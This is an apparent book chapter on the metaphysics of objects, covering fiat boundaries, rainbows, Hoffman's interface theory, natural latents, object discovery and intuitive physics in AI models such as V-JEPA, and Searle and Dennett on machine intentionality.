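*Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries* (Smith and Varzi, 1997) offers another way to distinguish incars from cars. A bona fide boundary follows some physical discontinuity or difference in quality, as the surface of a tennis ball does. A fiat boundary exists because people draw it. Examples are the border of Wyoming and the upper boundary of the Grand Canyon, where the canyon ends and the air above it begins. The incar's boundary at the garage door is also fiat, because it runs through a continuous piece of metal.

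Fiat objects are objective even though their boundaries depend partly on human decisions. Smith and Varzi quote Frege's remark that the North Sea is no less objective because people chose which part of the world's water to call by that name. Its shores are bona fide boundaries, but its boundary with the Atlantic is a fiat one. Nothing physical marks that line, but once people have drawn it, anyone can be wrong about which side a ship is on. Smith and Varzi also point out that people kill each other over fiat borders.

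Smith and Varzi call the distinction between fiat and bona fide objects absolute. Orion is a fiat object and each of its stars is a bona fide one, which appears to refute Goodman. But they also concede that in physics the surface of a solid body is fiat, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute distinction. The body consists of particles with gaps between them, and we give it a smooth surface in the way that someone draws a curve through scattered data.

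A better question may be how freely observers can choose where an object's edge lies. The Sun has no solid surface, and its gas thins out gradually. Astronomers usually place its edge in the layer where the gas stops being transparent. This layer is a few hundred kilometres thick, so they could have moved the edge within it by less than a thousandth of the Sun's radius, which is about 700,000 kilometres. The edge of a porcelain cup could be moved by only a few atoms' width, but the legislators who drew the border of Wyoming could have put it almost anywhere. Goodman is right that someone has to draw the edge of a star, but this gives us very little freedom in making stars.

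### Rainbows and waves

Some things seem to depend on observers and yet to be there for everyone. Mira and her brother stand ten metres apart in a field after a shower, and both point at a rainbow. Raindrops send red light back most strongly at about 42 degrees from the line from the Sun through the observer's head, so different drops look red to Mira and to her brother. If either of them walks towards the rainbow, it moves away, and the arch has no location in the rain.

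Smithson (2025), in *The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects*, suggests that we could call rainbows real and public in their own way, instead of concluding that each observer sees a private rainbow or that rainbows are hallucinations. A rainbow is public, roughly, if different people have experiences that fit together. It can exist unperceived if people would have had such experiences had they looked.

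The rainbow depends on where an observer stands, but a camera in the same spot would record it too. Even in an empty field, every point receives coloured light from its own ring of drops. How the colours look does depend on having eyes like ours. A person facing the Sun won't see a rainbow, even if she expects one.

Ocean waves depend on observers in a different way. A wave that crosses a bay carries very little water with it, because the water at each spot mostly moves in a small loop. The wave is a pattern that passes from one body of water to the next, and it will knock over a swimmer who never saw it coming. Observers mainly determine how waves are counted. Oceanographers often count a wave each time the surface rises through its average level. If small ripples ride on a long swell, a person who counts every crest may get twice as many waves as this method gives. Both counts can be correct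 because they measure different features of the same water.

Smithson thinks trees are more like rainbows than we suppose. On his view, a tree consists in a certain coherence among actual and possible experiences. An underlying physical reality keeps those experiences coherent, but it contains no trees. His argument assumes that many questions about what exists have easy answers for anyone who knows how to use the words. But philosophers who share that assumption, such as Amie Thomasson, also say that if there are particles "arranged chairwise", it follows trivially that there is a chair. A tree could then exist because of how its particles are arranged, whether or not anyone could experience it. Trees also differ from rainbows in that they stay put when people walk towards them from different sides.

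### Whose categories, and whose clusters?

Writers who have reached an intermediate position from phenomenology and cybernetics use "thing" in two senses. In the first, a thing is a cluster, a region of the world's stuff (perhaps particles or fields) whose parts interact more strongly with each other than with what is outside it. Clusters would exist even if nobody did. In the second, a thing is a category that an observer forms when she detects a pattern in her experience. When Mira sees a cup, the porcelain is a cluster in the world, and "cup" is a category she has formed. She has access to clusters only through her categories, so she may be wrong about them, but she is often justified in acting as if the two match.

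This fits several of our cases. The cup is a cluster because its parts pull on each other far more than they pull on the saucer. An incar isn't a cluster, because the metal just inside the garage door is attached as firmly to the metal just outside as to its other neighbours. Rainbows aren't clusters either, which is why they seem less like things.

But clusters vary in how tightly they are held together, and some contain others. A molecule is held together more tightly than a cup, and a cup more tightly than a flock of starlings. Nothing about the starlings determines how weak their interactions can be before there is no flock, or whether Mira should count one flock or two hundred birds. The interactions also don't determine when a cup that she has broken and repaired several times stops being the same cup. Observers have to decide these things, partly for practical reasons. On this point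 the position is close to Searle's, except that it relies on strength of interaction where he relies on intrinsic features.

Those who think observers select among existing objects point out that people who form their categories separately end up with similar ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. The babies must therefore have already largely worked out which things the word might refer to.

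However, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People in many cultures have picked out the three stars of Orion's belt as a row. The stars are at different distances and line up only when seen from this part of the galaxy, so there is no row for people to discover. They agree because they have similar eyes and look from the same place. Similar eyes could in principle explain all our agreement, including about cups. Hirsch himself thinks people don't count incars because they have an innate disposition to pick out other things.

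An innate disposition explains why Mira and her brother agree, but not why the disposition favours whatever holds together over whatever is inside a garage. Chicks have a similar disposition, although their ancestors and ours separated more than 300 million years ago. This is probably because cohesive things move, fall and bite as wholes, which mattered to both lines of ancestors. Needs explain some of the differences between creatures, such as the one between the agent who could lift the cup and the agent who could only push the saucer, but neither agent needed to treat half a cup as an object. So the success of very different creatures that act on similar groupings is stronger evidence for independent clusters than human agreement is.

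### Could evolution have hidden the world from us?

The American psychologist Donald Hoffman rejects this appeal to evolution. Natural selection favors perceptions that help an animal reproduce, and he argues that these will seldom match the structure of the world. On his interface theory, perceptions are like the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine by hiding how it works. If he is right, the fact that humans and chicks both see cohesive bodies reflects their needs and is not evidence of what is there.

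He and his colleagues have supported this with evolutionary models. In simulations that Fields describes, agents that respond only to payoffs outcompete those that respond to the actual amounts of resources. Suppose a waterhole can hold from one to five units of water. An animal does best with three, because it goes thirsty with less and risks drowning with more. Its payoffs for the five amounts are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. An animal that sees only payoffs needs three appearances, so two units look the same to it as four. Seeing the true amount would require five appearances, and the animal would gain nothing from the extra two. If perception takes a lot of resources, as *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) notes in discussing an early version of the model, evolution will tune it to payoffs.

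A later paper by Hoffman's group contains a proof called "Fitness Beats Truth". According to *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023), the proof assumes that states of the world have fixed relations to both the animal's sensory states and payoffs. Two animals with the same senses compete for territories. The truth-first animal works out the most probable state of each territory and chooses on that basis. The fitness-first animal chooses the territory with the highest expected payoff.

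Suppose a glimpse of one valley suggests a 40 percent chance of ideal conditions, worth 10, and a 30 percent chance each of drought and flood, both worth nothing. The other is certain to be either slightly too dry or slightly too wet, both worth 7. The truth-first animal takes the first valley to be ideal and goes there, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The fitness-first animal goes to the second and gets 7. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) reports the general result that fitness-first animals drive truth-first animals to extinction.

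The truth-first animal loses because it ignores a 60 percent chance that its best guess is wrong, not because it represents the world accurately. An animal that kept track of every probability could calculate the same averages as its rival and would choose the same valley. Hoffman could reply that the winner doesn't need to represent drought or flood at all, since it could associate each glimpse with an average payoff, which is true as long as the payoffs never change.

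Marlene Berke and colleagues replied to the interface theory in 2022 with simulations in which an animal has several independent goals. They also assumed that perception doesn't change whenever the goal does. A stick may be firewood at one moment and a weapon the next, but it looks the same. As the number of goals grew, the difference between perceivers tuned to payoffs and accurate perceivers disappeared.

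Suppose the animal at the waterhole also bathes there, and more water is always better for bathing, with payoffs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the five amounts. Two units and four units are still equally good for drinking, but four are better for bathing. An animal whose perception has to serve both purposes must therefore distinguish all five amounts.

This reply seems good for features that matter to many activities, such as size, distance and solidity. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* similarly argues that an animal needs accurate internal models for vision, whereas shortcuts may be enough for other tasks. Berke's result gives no reason to expect accuracy about things that don't affect any goal. The result also depends on perception being fairly rigid, but what people know can change how they see an ambiguous picture, even if it doesn't change how a stick looks in daylight.

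Other criticisms of Hoffman are less convincing. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem circular because evolution by definition favours whatever improves fitness. But the definition doesn't tell us whether accurate perception improves fitness, which is the point in dispute. *Evolving useful delusions* describes populations in which agents cooperate because they misperceive their own payoffs, so evolution may not always favour an accurate view of payoffs either. However, an agent who began to see her payoffs accurately could exploit her neighbours, at least for a while.

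The models don't support the existence claim, whatever they show about accuracy. They all start with a world in definite states, such as amounts of water in a valley, and the payoffs depend on those states. Hoffman goes on to propose that only minds are real, but an animal's inability to tell two units of water from four doesn't mean that the animal created the water.

### When must two minds be able to translate?

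Wentworth and Lorell ask when one mind's concepts are guaranteed to be translatable into another's, even if the two minds divide up the world differently. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a generative model that uses hidden variables, or latents, to explain what they observe. Their latents may be quite different. Call Alice's latent A and Bob's B, and let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both can observe, such as two separate pockets of air in a kitchen.

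The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. It also assumes mediation, which means that each latent accounts for everything the two parts have to do with each other:

p(X₁, X₂ | A) = p(X₁ | A) p(X₂ | A)

and likewise for B. This has the same form as the condition for a Markov blanket. If A is the temperature of the kitchen, someone who knows it learns nothing more about the molecules in one pocket by studying those in the other.

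Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers also meets a condition called redundancy:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

She could work out A from either part alone. Temperature meets this condition, at least approximately, because a thermometer in either pocket gives the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

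Given the value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So B determines A. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either one trivially mediates. If A must be a function of whatever latent he chooses, Alice must be able to work out A from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

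The theorem allows for small errors, which matters because real cases are seldom exact. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results almost always agree. Knowing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

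Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist, and they don't estimate how often they do. Redundancy is the hard condition to meet. Suppose two friends each tell Mira whether it rained in a distant town, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If rain and no rain were equally likely beforehand, one friend's report leaves her with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the rain is far from being a natural latent over the two reports. With a hundred such friends in two groups of fifty, either group's reports would leave her with almost no uncertainty.

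We should therefore expect natural latents where the world contains many copies of the same information. A cup reflects light in every direction, so two sets of views from all round it will both reveal its shape and handle. Two single views might not both reveal the handle, because the bowl can hide it from one side. Many facts about objects, such as whether the post office still empties a postbox, leave no such copies.

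The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. It guarantees nothing if they disagree about that as well, or if their predictions differ, as they might if only one of them knew that cups come off saucers.

Even when all the conditions hold, two observers can translate each other's descriptions and still disagree about what exists. Suppose Alice tracks the position of a car as it leaves a garage, while Bob tracks an incar and an outcar. She can calculate the lengths of his two objects from the car's position, and he can calculate the car's position from those lengths. They will never disagree about where the metal is, but Bob can still maintain that two things met at the garage door, while Alice maintains that one car drove through it.

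## Do artificial systems divide the world into objects as we do?

Alice, who tracks a car, and Bob, who tracks an incar and an outcar, could both be computer programs. But if a programmer had typed "car" into Alice's model, we would learn only how the programmer divides up a garage. To learn whether machines find the same objects as people, we need machines that work out at least some of their divisions for themselves. In some designs those divisions depend on what the machine does, while in others the machine learns from pictures or videos without acting in the scene.

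### The bee I am chasing

In 1987 Philip Agre and David Chapman described Pengi, a program that played a video game called Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees try to sting it, and can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. Pengi represented things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the bee I am chasing" or "the block I am pushing". Many programs of the time would instead have given each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and tracked its location.

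Pengi had a handful of visual markers. It could place a marker on something on the screen, and the marker moved with it. A rule might make Pengi kick the block beside the penguin whenever the bee it was chasing was in line with that block. The same rule worked for every bee, because Pengi only had to move the marker to a different bee.

The markers worked like the haulage manager's pins. Pengi could follow one bee for as long as a marker stayed on it, without any description that distinguished that bee from the rest. Once it moved the marker to a second bee, it could no longer distinguish the first from the others. Pengi couldn't identify a bee it had chased before, or keep track of more things than it had markers, because it had almost no other memory of the game.

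So Pengi's activity determined which bee it followed and what it took that bee to be, but not where the bee ended and the ice began. The game's designers had already divided the screen into objects such as bees and blocks, which Pengi's simulated visual system received ready-made. Pengi was directed at a particular bee in the minimal sense that its behaviour followed that bee around the screen.

### Objects from bumps

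In *Artificial Interactionism*, Guillermin and Georgeon (2022) propose that a machine should build the things it perceives out of its own interactions. Their program starts an interaction and receives the outcome as input, whereas in the usual design sensors first deliver information about the world and the program then decides what to do.

Suppose a robot in a dark room can try to roll forward and learns only whether it moved or bumped into something. It may discover that after a bump it can turn, roll a little way, turn back, roll past, and then turn around and bump into the far side. A box would produce this pattern, but a wall spanning the room would not. If the robot can also push, it may find that the place where it bumps has shifted, much as Mira's kettle comes away in her hand.

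This would avoid the risk of circularity in explanations based on forecasts, because a bump isn't already about a box. How the robot divides the world would also depend on its abilities. If it couldn't push, it would have no reason to distinguish a loose box from a pillar. But the evidence so far is thin. Guillermin and Georgeon's program shows only basic learning in a simulated environment, a much simpler task than finding the cups in a kitchen.

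It is also unclear whether a robot that expected the right bumps would be directed at the box or only at the bumps. Guillermin and Georgeon discuss phenomenalism, the view that physical objects are just patterns in experience. If that view is right, there is no difference between the two. Anyone who rejects it needs something else to connect the robot's expectations with the box, and the obvious candidate is that the robot keeps running into the box.

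### Slots and outlines

Many networks learn to find objects without physically interacting with them. In object-centric learning, a network has to encode each object in a picture separately from the background and the other objects. One common method is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network has a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers that can come to describe one part of the picture.

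The network first describes every small patch of the picture in numbers. It then calculates a score, s(i, k), for how well patch *i* fits slot *k*, and shares the patch out among the slots:

w(i, k) = exp(s(i, k)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j))

The shares of each patch add up to 1, so the slots compete. If a patch of porcelain scores 2 for one slot and 0 for the only other slot, the first gets 88 percent of it. Each slot then updates its description from its shares of the patches, and the network repeats the process a few times. Finally, the network reconstructs the picture from the slots alone, and training reduces its errors. The training data don't mark where the objects are. If objects end up in separate slots, it is because separate descriptions make the picture easier to reconstruct. The number of slots limits how finely the network can divide a scene. With only two, it can't give a cup, a saucer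 and a table a slot each.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have largely reached the field's original goal with segmentation models, which learn to outline things from pictures that already have outlines. On computer-generated scenes with 11 to 23 objects each, the best slot method scored 29.9 out of 100 for how well its outlines fitted the objects. Two segmentation models scored 63.8 and 69.7, although neither had trained on those scenes.

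This is a strong practical result, but a segmentation model finds the objects we do partly because people supplied examples of them. The scores also depend on a right answer set by whoever made the scenes, who placed scanned items in them and counted each item as one object. In *What are Objects*, a talk to researchers in this field, Greff (2020) said that they still had no general definition of an object.

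Rubinstein and colleagues treat dividing a picture and choosing the part that matters as separate problems, and find that the choice remains difficult. They don't claim that the right division depends on the task. In one test, a program had to tell land birds from sea birds when either could appear against land or sea. In the group of pictures where it was least accurate, it was right 83.6 percent of the time. When it cut out one region and ignored the rest, it was right 86.8 percent of the time if it chose the region itself, and 96.0 percent if the researchers let it use the correct answer to choose. In another test, it was less accurate when it chose the region itself than when it used the whole picture.

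Someone who wanted to know where a picture was taken could use the same outlines, but she would need the background instead of the bird. Her task changes which part she uses, but not where the parts begin and end. Someone counting feathers would need different outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues want researchers to judge these methods by their usefulness in real applications, and *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* proposes a single score that measures both how well a method locates objects and how useful its representations are. If usefulness is part of the standard, the best way to divide an image could vary with the task.

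An outline in a still picture is also an object only in a limited sense, because it doesn't show whether the region would move in one piece or still be there after something passed in front of it.

### A ball that falls through the floor

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) looked for expectations of this kind in V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA has no slots, outlines or actions. During training, the researchers hide parts of a video, and one part of the network, the predictor, predicts how another, the encoder, would represent the hidden parts. This representation is abstract, so the predictor doesn't have to get every pixel right.

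The test is modeled on studies of infants. V-JEPA processes two matching videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. Its "surprise" is the distance between its prediction and the encoder's description of what happens next. It passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible video, so guessing would give a score of 50 percent. V-JEPA scored 98 percent on a test called IntPhys, and 66 and 62 percent on two others. A model that predicted pixels and language models that accept video did little better than chance.

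V-JEPA did better than untrained networks on tests of whether things persist, move continuously and keep their shape. It showed no reliable gain on colour, collisions or whether solid things block each other. Training on only 128 hours of video was enough to beat chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can acquire such expectations without built-in knowledge of objects. If so, it acquires them differently from chicks, which kept expecting continuous motion after thousands of counterexamples.

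Later tests make this conclusion look premature. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic scenes, in which obstacles or the camera's movement hide things from view. V-JEPA's accuracy fell to 54 percent. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 percent, and people scored 96.4 percent.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found evidence of what the surprise score may be measuring. They made videos of a ball above either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or fell past it. The table compares V-JEPA 2's average prediction error for the two endings.

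| | Ball stops | Ball falls |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2 predicted falling more accurately than stopping, whatever was underneath. Its prediction error was therefore lower when a ball fell through a solid platform than when the ball landed on it. A ball over a gap should fall, so a researcher who tested only that case would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 understood support.

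*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the place where a hidden ball should be. The study compared this prediction with the encoder's representations of two versions of the scene, one with the ball still moving there and one without it. Just after the ball disappeared, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92 percent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, it was closer to that version in none of them. The same model had scored 84 percent on the IntPhys benchmark.

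When a box closed over a ball, the encoder's output still carried enough information 3.5 seconds later to tell what was inside, but the predictor made almost no use of it. The result also depends on the conditions, since one of the three versions of V-JEPA 2 kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds when Xie and Alanwar hid most of the surrounding picture as well as the ball. After 3,000 training steps on scenes with containers, the predictor kept the ball in the box every time. Training with and without containers both raised the IntPhys score to 93 percent, so the score is a poor guide to whether a model keeps track of hidden things.

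The most plausible minimal expectation for perceiving a body was a readiness to resume following the body after something hides it. V-JEPA 2's predictor mostly lacks this readiness for a moving ball, although it can acquire it. So a network can contain information about a ball without following it.

A model's surprise may not concern the right part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a version of V-JEPA on videos from head-mounted cameras worn by babies and young children. They then compared the model's surprise over the whole picture with its surprise at the place where the impossible event occurred. Early in training, the two measures disagreed on 28.7 percent of the pairs. In 19 of the 150 pairs, the model passed on the whole picture but failed at the event itself. By the end of training, the measures disagreed on only about 11 percent, but a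 correct result still doesn't show that the model reacted to the object.

All these versions of V-JEPA learned from video. Other models also receive an agent's actions and predict what will follow. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one whose prediction error rises when an object suddenly jumps to another place. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compares it with a new model that learns from the different results of two actions in the same situation. In the tests, either the controlled object made a jump that no action could produce, or something changed colour. In a task with two rooms, the new model's error was 7.5 times as high for the jump as for the colour change, compared with 1.3 times for LeWorldModel. The new model's ratio was also higher in two other tasks, though by a smaller margin.

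This is some evidence that learning what its actions can do makes a machine rely more on an object's position than on its appearance, as babies do when they use motion and ignore colour. But the tasks are simple, and Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes also increased errors in three models that take account of actions.

### Counting keys

The strongest general-purpose models, which accept both text and pictures, make fewer and different mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. But when they were given four versions of each question and four tries at each version, they got all 16 answers right for an average of 86 percent of the questions.

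The remaining errors are mostly visual. For all 18 models together, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. The largest groups were mistakes about a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 percent). About one in six failures involved something partly hidden, such as keys bunched together on a ring. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When one model reasoned for longer, its reliability rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and similar questions but by only 3 on visual ones. (These groupings are approximate, because another AI model did most of the sorting.)

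On the first draft of the questions, people showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the visual ones and worst on the mathematical ones. This suggests that the models don't see quite as we do, even when they give the same answers.

These errors don't show that the models divide the world differently than we do. A model can correctly single out an object and still get its position wrong. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element, so the models presumably found most of the keys. Where keys overlap, a viewer has to decide which visible pieces belong to the same key, as the babies did with the two ends of the rod. The models seem to fail in these hard cases but otherwise count the things we count. Their answers ought to be much stranger if they tracked incars.

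How bad the errors look depends heavily on how researchers choose the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, went further and removed questions that models found easy. The best of their eight models solved 65.6 percent of the remaining questions within three tries, and none solved more than 27.5 percent of the counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 20 percent of failures on its intuitive questions to mistaking what an object is, who a person is or what role they play. These mistakes are closer to taking a bush for a bear than to miscounting bushes. In contrast, *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 94 percent at judging which things are nearer or further to the left, while people scored 87 percent, though the people and the models answered different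 sets of questions.

A correct count is good evidence that a model's processing is sensitive to how many keys there are. It is weaker evidence that the model singled out each key, because people can estimate the size of a crowd without picking out anyone in it. A correct count also leaves open whether the word "keys" in the model's answer refers to the keys.

### What a capable agent must have learned

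All of this evidence comes from particular machines. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent, whatever its design, that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified version, an agent must commit with its first move to one of two goals, either lifting a cup successfully more than 60 times in 100 tries or succeeding no more than 60 times. If it is competent and its chance of success on each try is well above 0.6, it will choose the first goal. By changing the threshold of 60 and seeing where the choice switches, an observer can estimate the chance of success without looking inside the agent.

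Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, δ is 0.5 for an agent that is at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. If P is also 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and by at most 0.05 when it can handle 401. Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. It recovered a fairly accurate model even when the agents failed completely at some goals.

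The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can observe only part of it.

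This is good evidence that capable agents have expectations, but it doesn't show that they divide the world into objects. The theorist lists the possible states in advance. For the lifter on the shelf, the theorem would guarantee accurate probabilities for getting from each of the 25 states to each of the others. The lifter could store the same probabilities in one large table or in separate tables for a cup and a saucer, and only the separate tables would represent the cup and the saucer as two things.

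The theorist can't list just any states, though, because the proof requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. The pusher can't separate the cup from the saucer, so the theorem applies to it only if the states listed are the five in which they are together. So what an agent must have learned about depends on what it can do, which fits the selection claim.

The theorem also does not show that an agent is directed at anything. It concerns only what the agent does, so it would apply equally to an enormous table that listed the right action for every situation and goal. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists in the agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions, but not that the agent uses the model for planning. They also draw no conclusion about what the agent knows.

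### Stripes, wasps and hoverflies

In *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) try to explain how an agent comes to divide the world into objects. They start with differing states of the world and a body that some of those states attract or repel, without assuming a list of objects. On their view, an organism constructs objects to classify causes and anticipate what will be good or bad for it.

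Bennett and colleagues think of a policy as a constraint on what an organism does. Let E_I be everything it could do in the situations it meets, E_π everything compatible with the policy, and O the responses that keep it alive. A policy is correct if:

E_I ∩ E_π = O

Suppose a creature meets a bee, a wasp and a small fly, and stays healthy if it eats the fly and avoids the other two. It would do this if it had learned the policy "eat whatever has no stripes and avoid the rest", but also if it had learned "eat whatever is smaller than a bee and avoid the rest". If it then met a small hoverfly, which is striped but harmless, it would avoid it like a wasp under the first policy and eat it like a fly under the second. Nothing in the creature's past determines which policy it has learned.

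This is an attractive account of how needs could give rise to *kinds* of things, so it supports a version of the content claim. It gives less support to the selection claim, because a creature can avoid stripes without any view about where one wasp ends and the next begins, or whether a swarm is one thing or many. Bennett and colleagues come closer to explaining how a creature picks out individuals with what they call a causal identity, a policy that classifies what some other system does. A creature that can distinguish the wasp's movements from those of a leaf in the wind has begun to treat the wasp as a single source of events.

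The account also allows for mistakes. If the creature eats the wasp, it has made a mistake by the standard of its own survival, whereas V-JEPA 2 is not harmed when it loses track of a ball. But while natural selection determines which responses are correct for an organism, somebody has to choose a robot's goal or reward, and that choice already influences which things the robot will learn to treat alike.

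## Are an artificial system's intentional states a fact about it or about its observers?

A thermometer's reading is about the temperature because people built the thermometer to measure temperature and use it that way. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, observes that a thermometer with a wrong reading has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. If Mira thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she has made a mistake, and nobody had to interpret her thought to make it about a dog. One might think that a robot's states are like the thermometer's reading, and are about things only because its designers had those things in mind, since somebody chooses the robot's goal or reward.

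### Original and intrinsic intentionality

Philosophers often use "original" and "intrinsic" interchangeably for the sort of intentionality that Mira has and the thermometer lacks, but it helps to separate them. Intentionality is original if it didn't come from another mind's intentionality, and intrinsic if it doesn't now depend on anyone's interpretation.

Suppose engineers build a robot to collect cups and then abandon it on an island. If its states are still about cups when nobody is left to interpret them, its intentionality is intrinsic but not original, since it came from the engineers. Now suppose what Mira believes depends partly on how an interpreter would make sense of her behaviour. Her intentionality would be original, since nobody gave it to her, but not intrinsic. So the fact that someone designed a machine doesn't show that its states need an interpreter.

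The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people and machines were alike in this respect. In his best-known example, a vending machine built for American quarters makes an error when it accepts a worthless metal disc. The owner then moves the machine to Panama, where people use it with a local coin of the same size. That coin puts the machine into the same internal state as a quarter did, but accepting it is now correct. Dennett held that nothing inside the machine settles what this state is about, and that the same is true of us, with natural selection in the owner's role. Even so, our intentionality would count as original by the definition above, because natural selection isn't a mind. It is harder to say whether our intentionality is also intrinsic.

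### Who reads the ones and zeros?

Searle is best known for arguing that he could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains that this argument was about what a machine's symbols mean, while his later, more radical argument is about whether the machine has any symbols.

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* starts from the fact that a computer can be made of almost anything, including water pipes or trained pigeons, as long as something in it can count as 0 and 1. Nobody says this about carburettors, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. He gives the example of a circuit where 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits. Suppose a gate in this circuit puts out 7 volts only when both inputs are at 7. If 7 volts means 1 and 4 volts means 0, the gate computes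 "and". If the meanings are swapped, it computes "or", because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is. Measuring the voltages therefore won't show which function the gate computes.

Searle adds that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. He accepts that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations between states. (If Mira had typed a different letter, a computer running WordStar would have responded differently, but the wall would not have.) But he thinks a deeper problem would remain, which is that computing is observer-relative, like being a screwdriver. Something computes only relative to someone who assigns it a computational interpretation. For a computer from a shop, that person is the user, and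 Searle asks who the user would be if the brain were a computer.

The gate supports Searle, but it also shows that the observer decides little. No choice of labels will make it compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. That happens in two of the four possible cases, but this gate puts out 7 volts in only one. Relabelling the wires can make the output count as 1 in one case or three, but never in two. So it is a fact about the gate that observers can read it as computing some functions and not others.

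If Searle is right, running a program can't be what gives a system intentional states. It doesn't follow that a computer has none, because a computer also has physical processes that don't depend on how anyone describes them. Searle believes that such processes produce intentional states in brains, and his argument about computation leaves open whether they could do so in silicon.

### What would a Martian miss?

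Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a strategy for predicting what something will do, which he calls the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. On Dennett's view, anything we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He thinks whether something is a believer is an objective matter, though only someone who adopts the strategy can discern it.

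*Dennett y el realismo fisicista* traces another of Dennett's examples to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the example, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict our every movement without treating us as believers. They have no use for our beliefs, so perhaps beliefs exist only from the point of view of creatures who can't do the physics. According to Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett answers that these Martians would miss patterns in human behaviour that are perfectly objective but can be described only from the intentional stance.

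*Real Patterns* gives the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will presumably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour or typeface will matter less than changing what people take it to mean. A Martian could calculate each passer-by's path from the light entering her eyes, but he might never notice that countless physically different signs would have had the same effect.

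In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a mathematical account of what makes a pattern real. Listing a frame of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, and the frame has a pattern if some description of it is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone has thought of the description. Suppose the frame shows five black bars, and 1 percent of the dots are the wrong colour. Ten bits are enough to locate each wrong dot, so a description needs 90 bits for the nine exceptions plus a short rule for the bars. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the best code still needs only about 730 bits. If half are wrong, describing the frame as bars with exceptions saves no bits.

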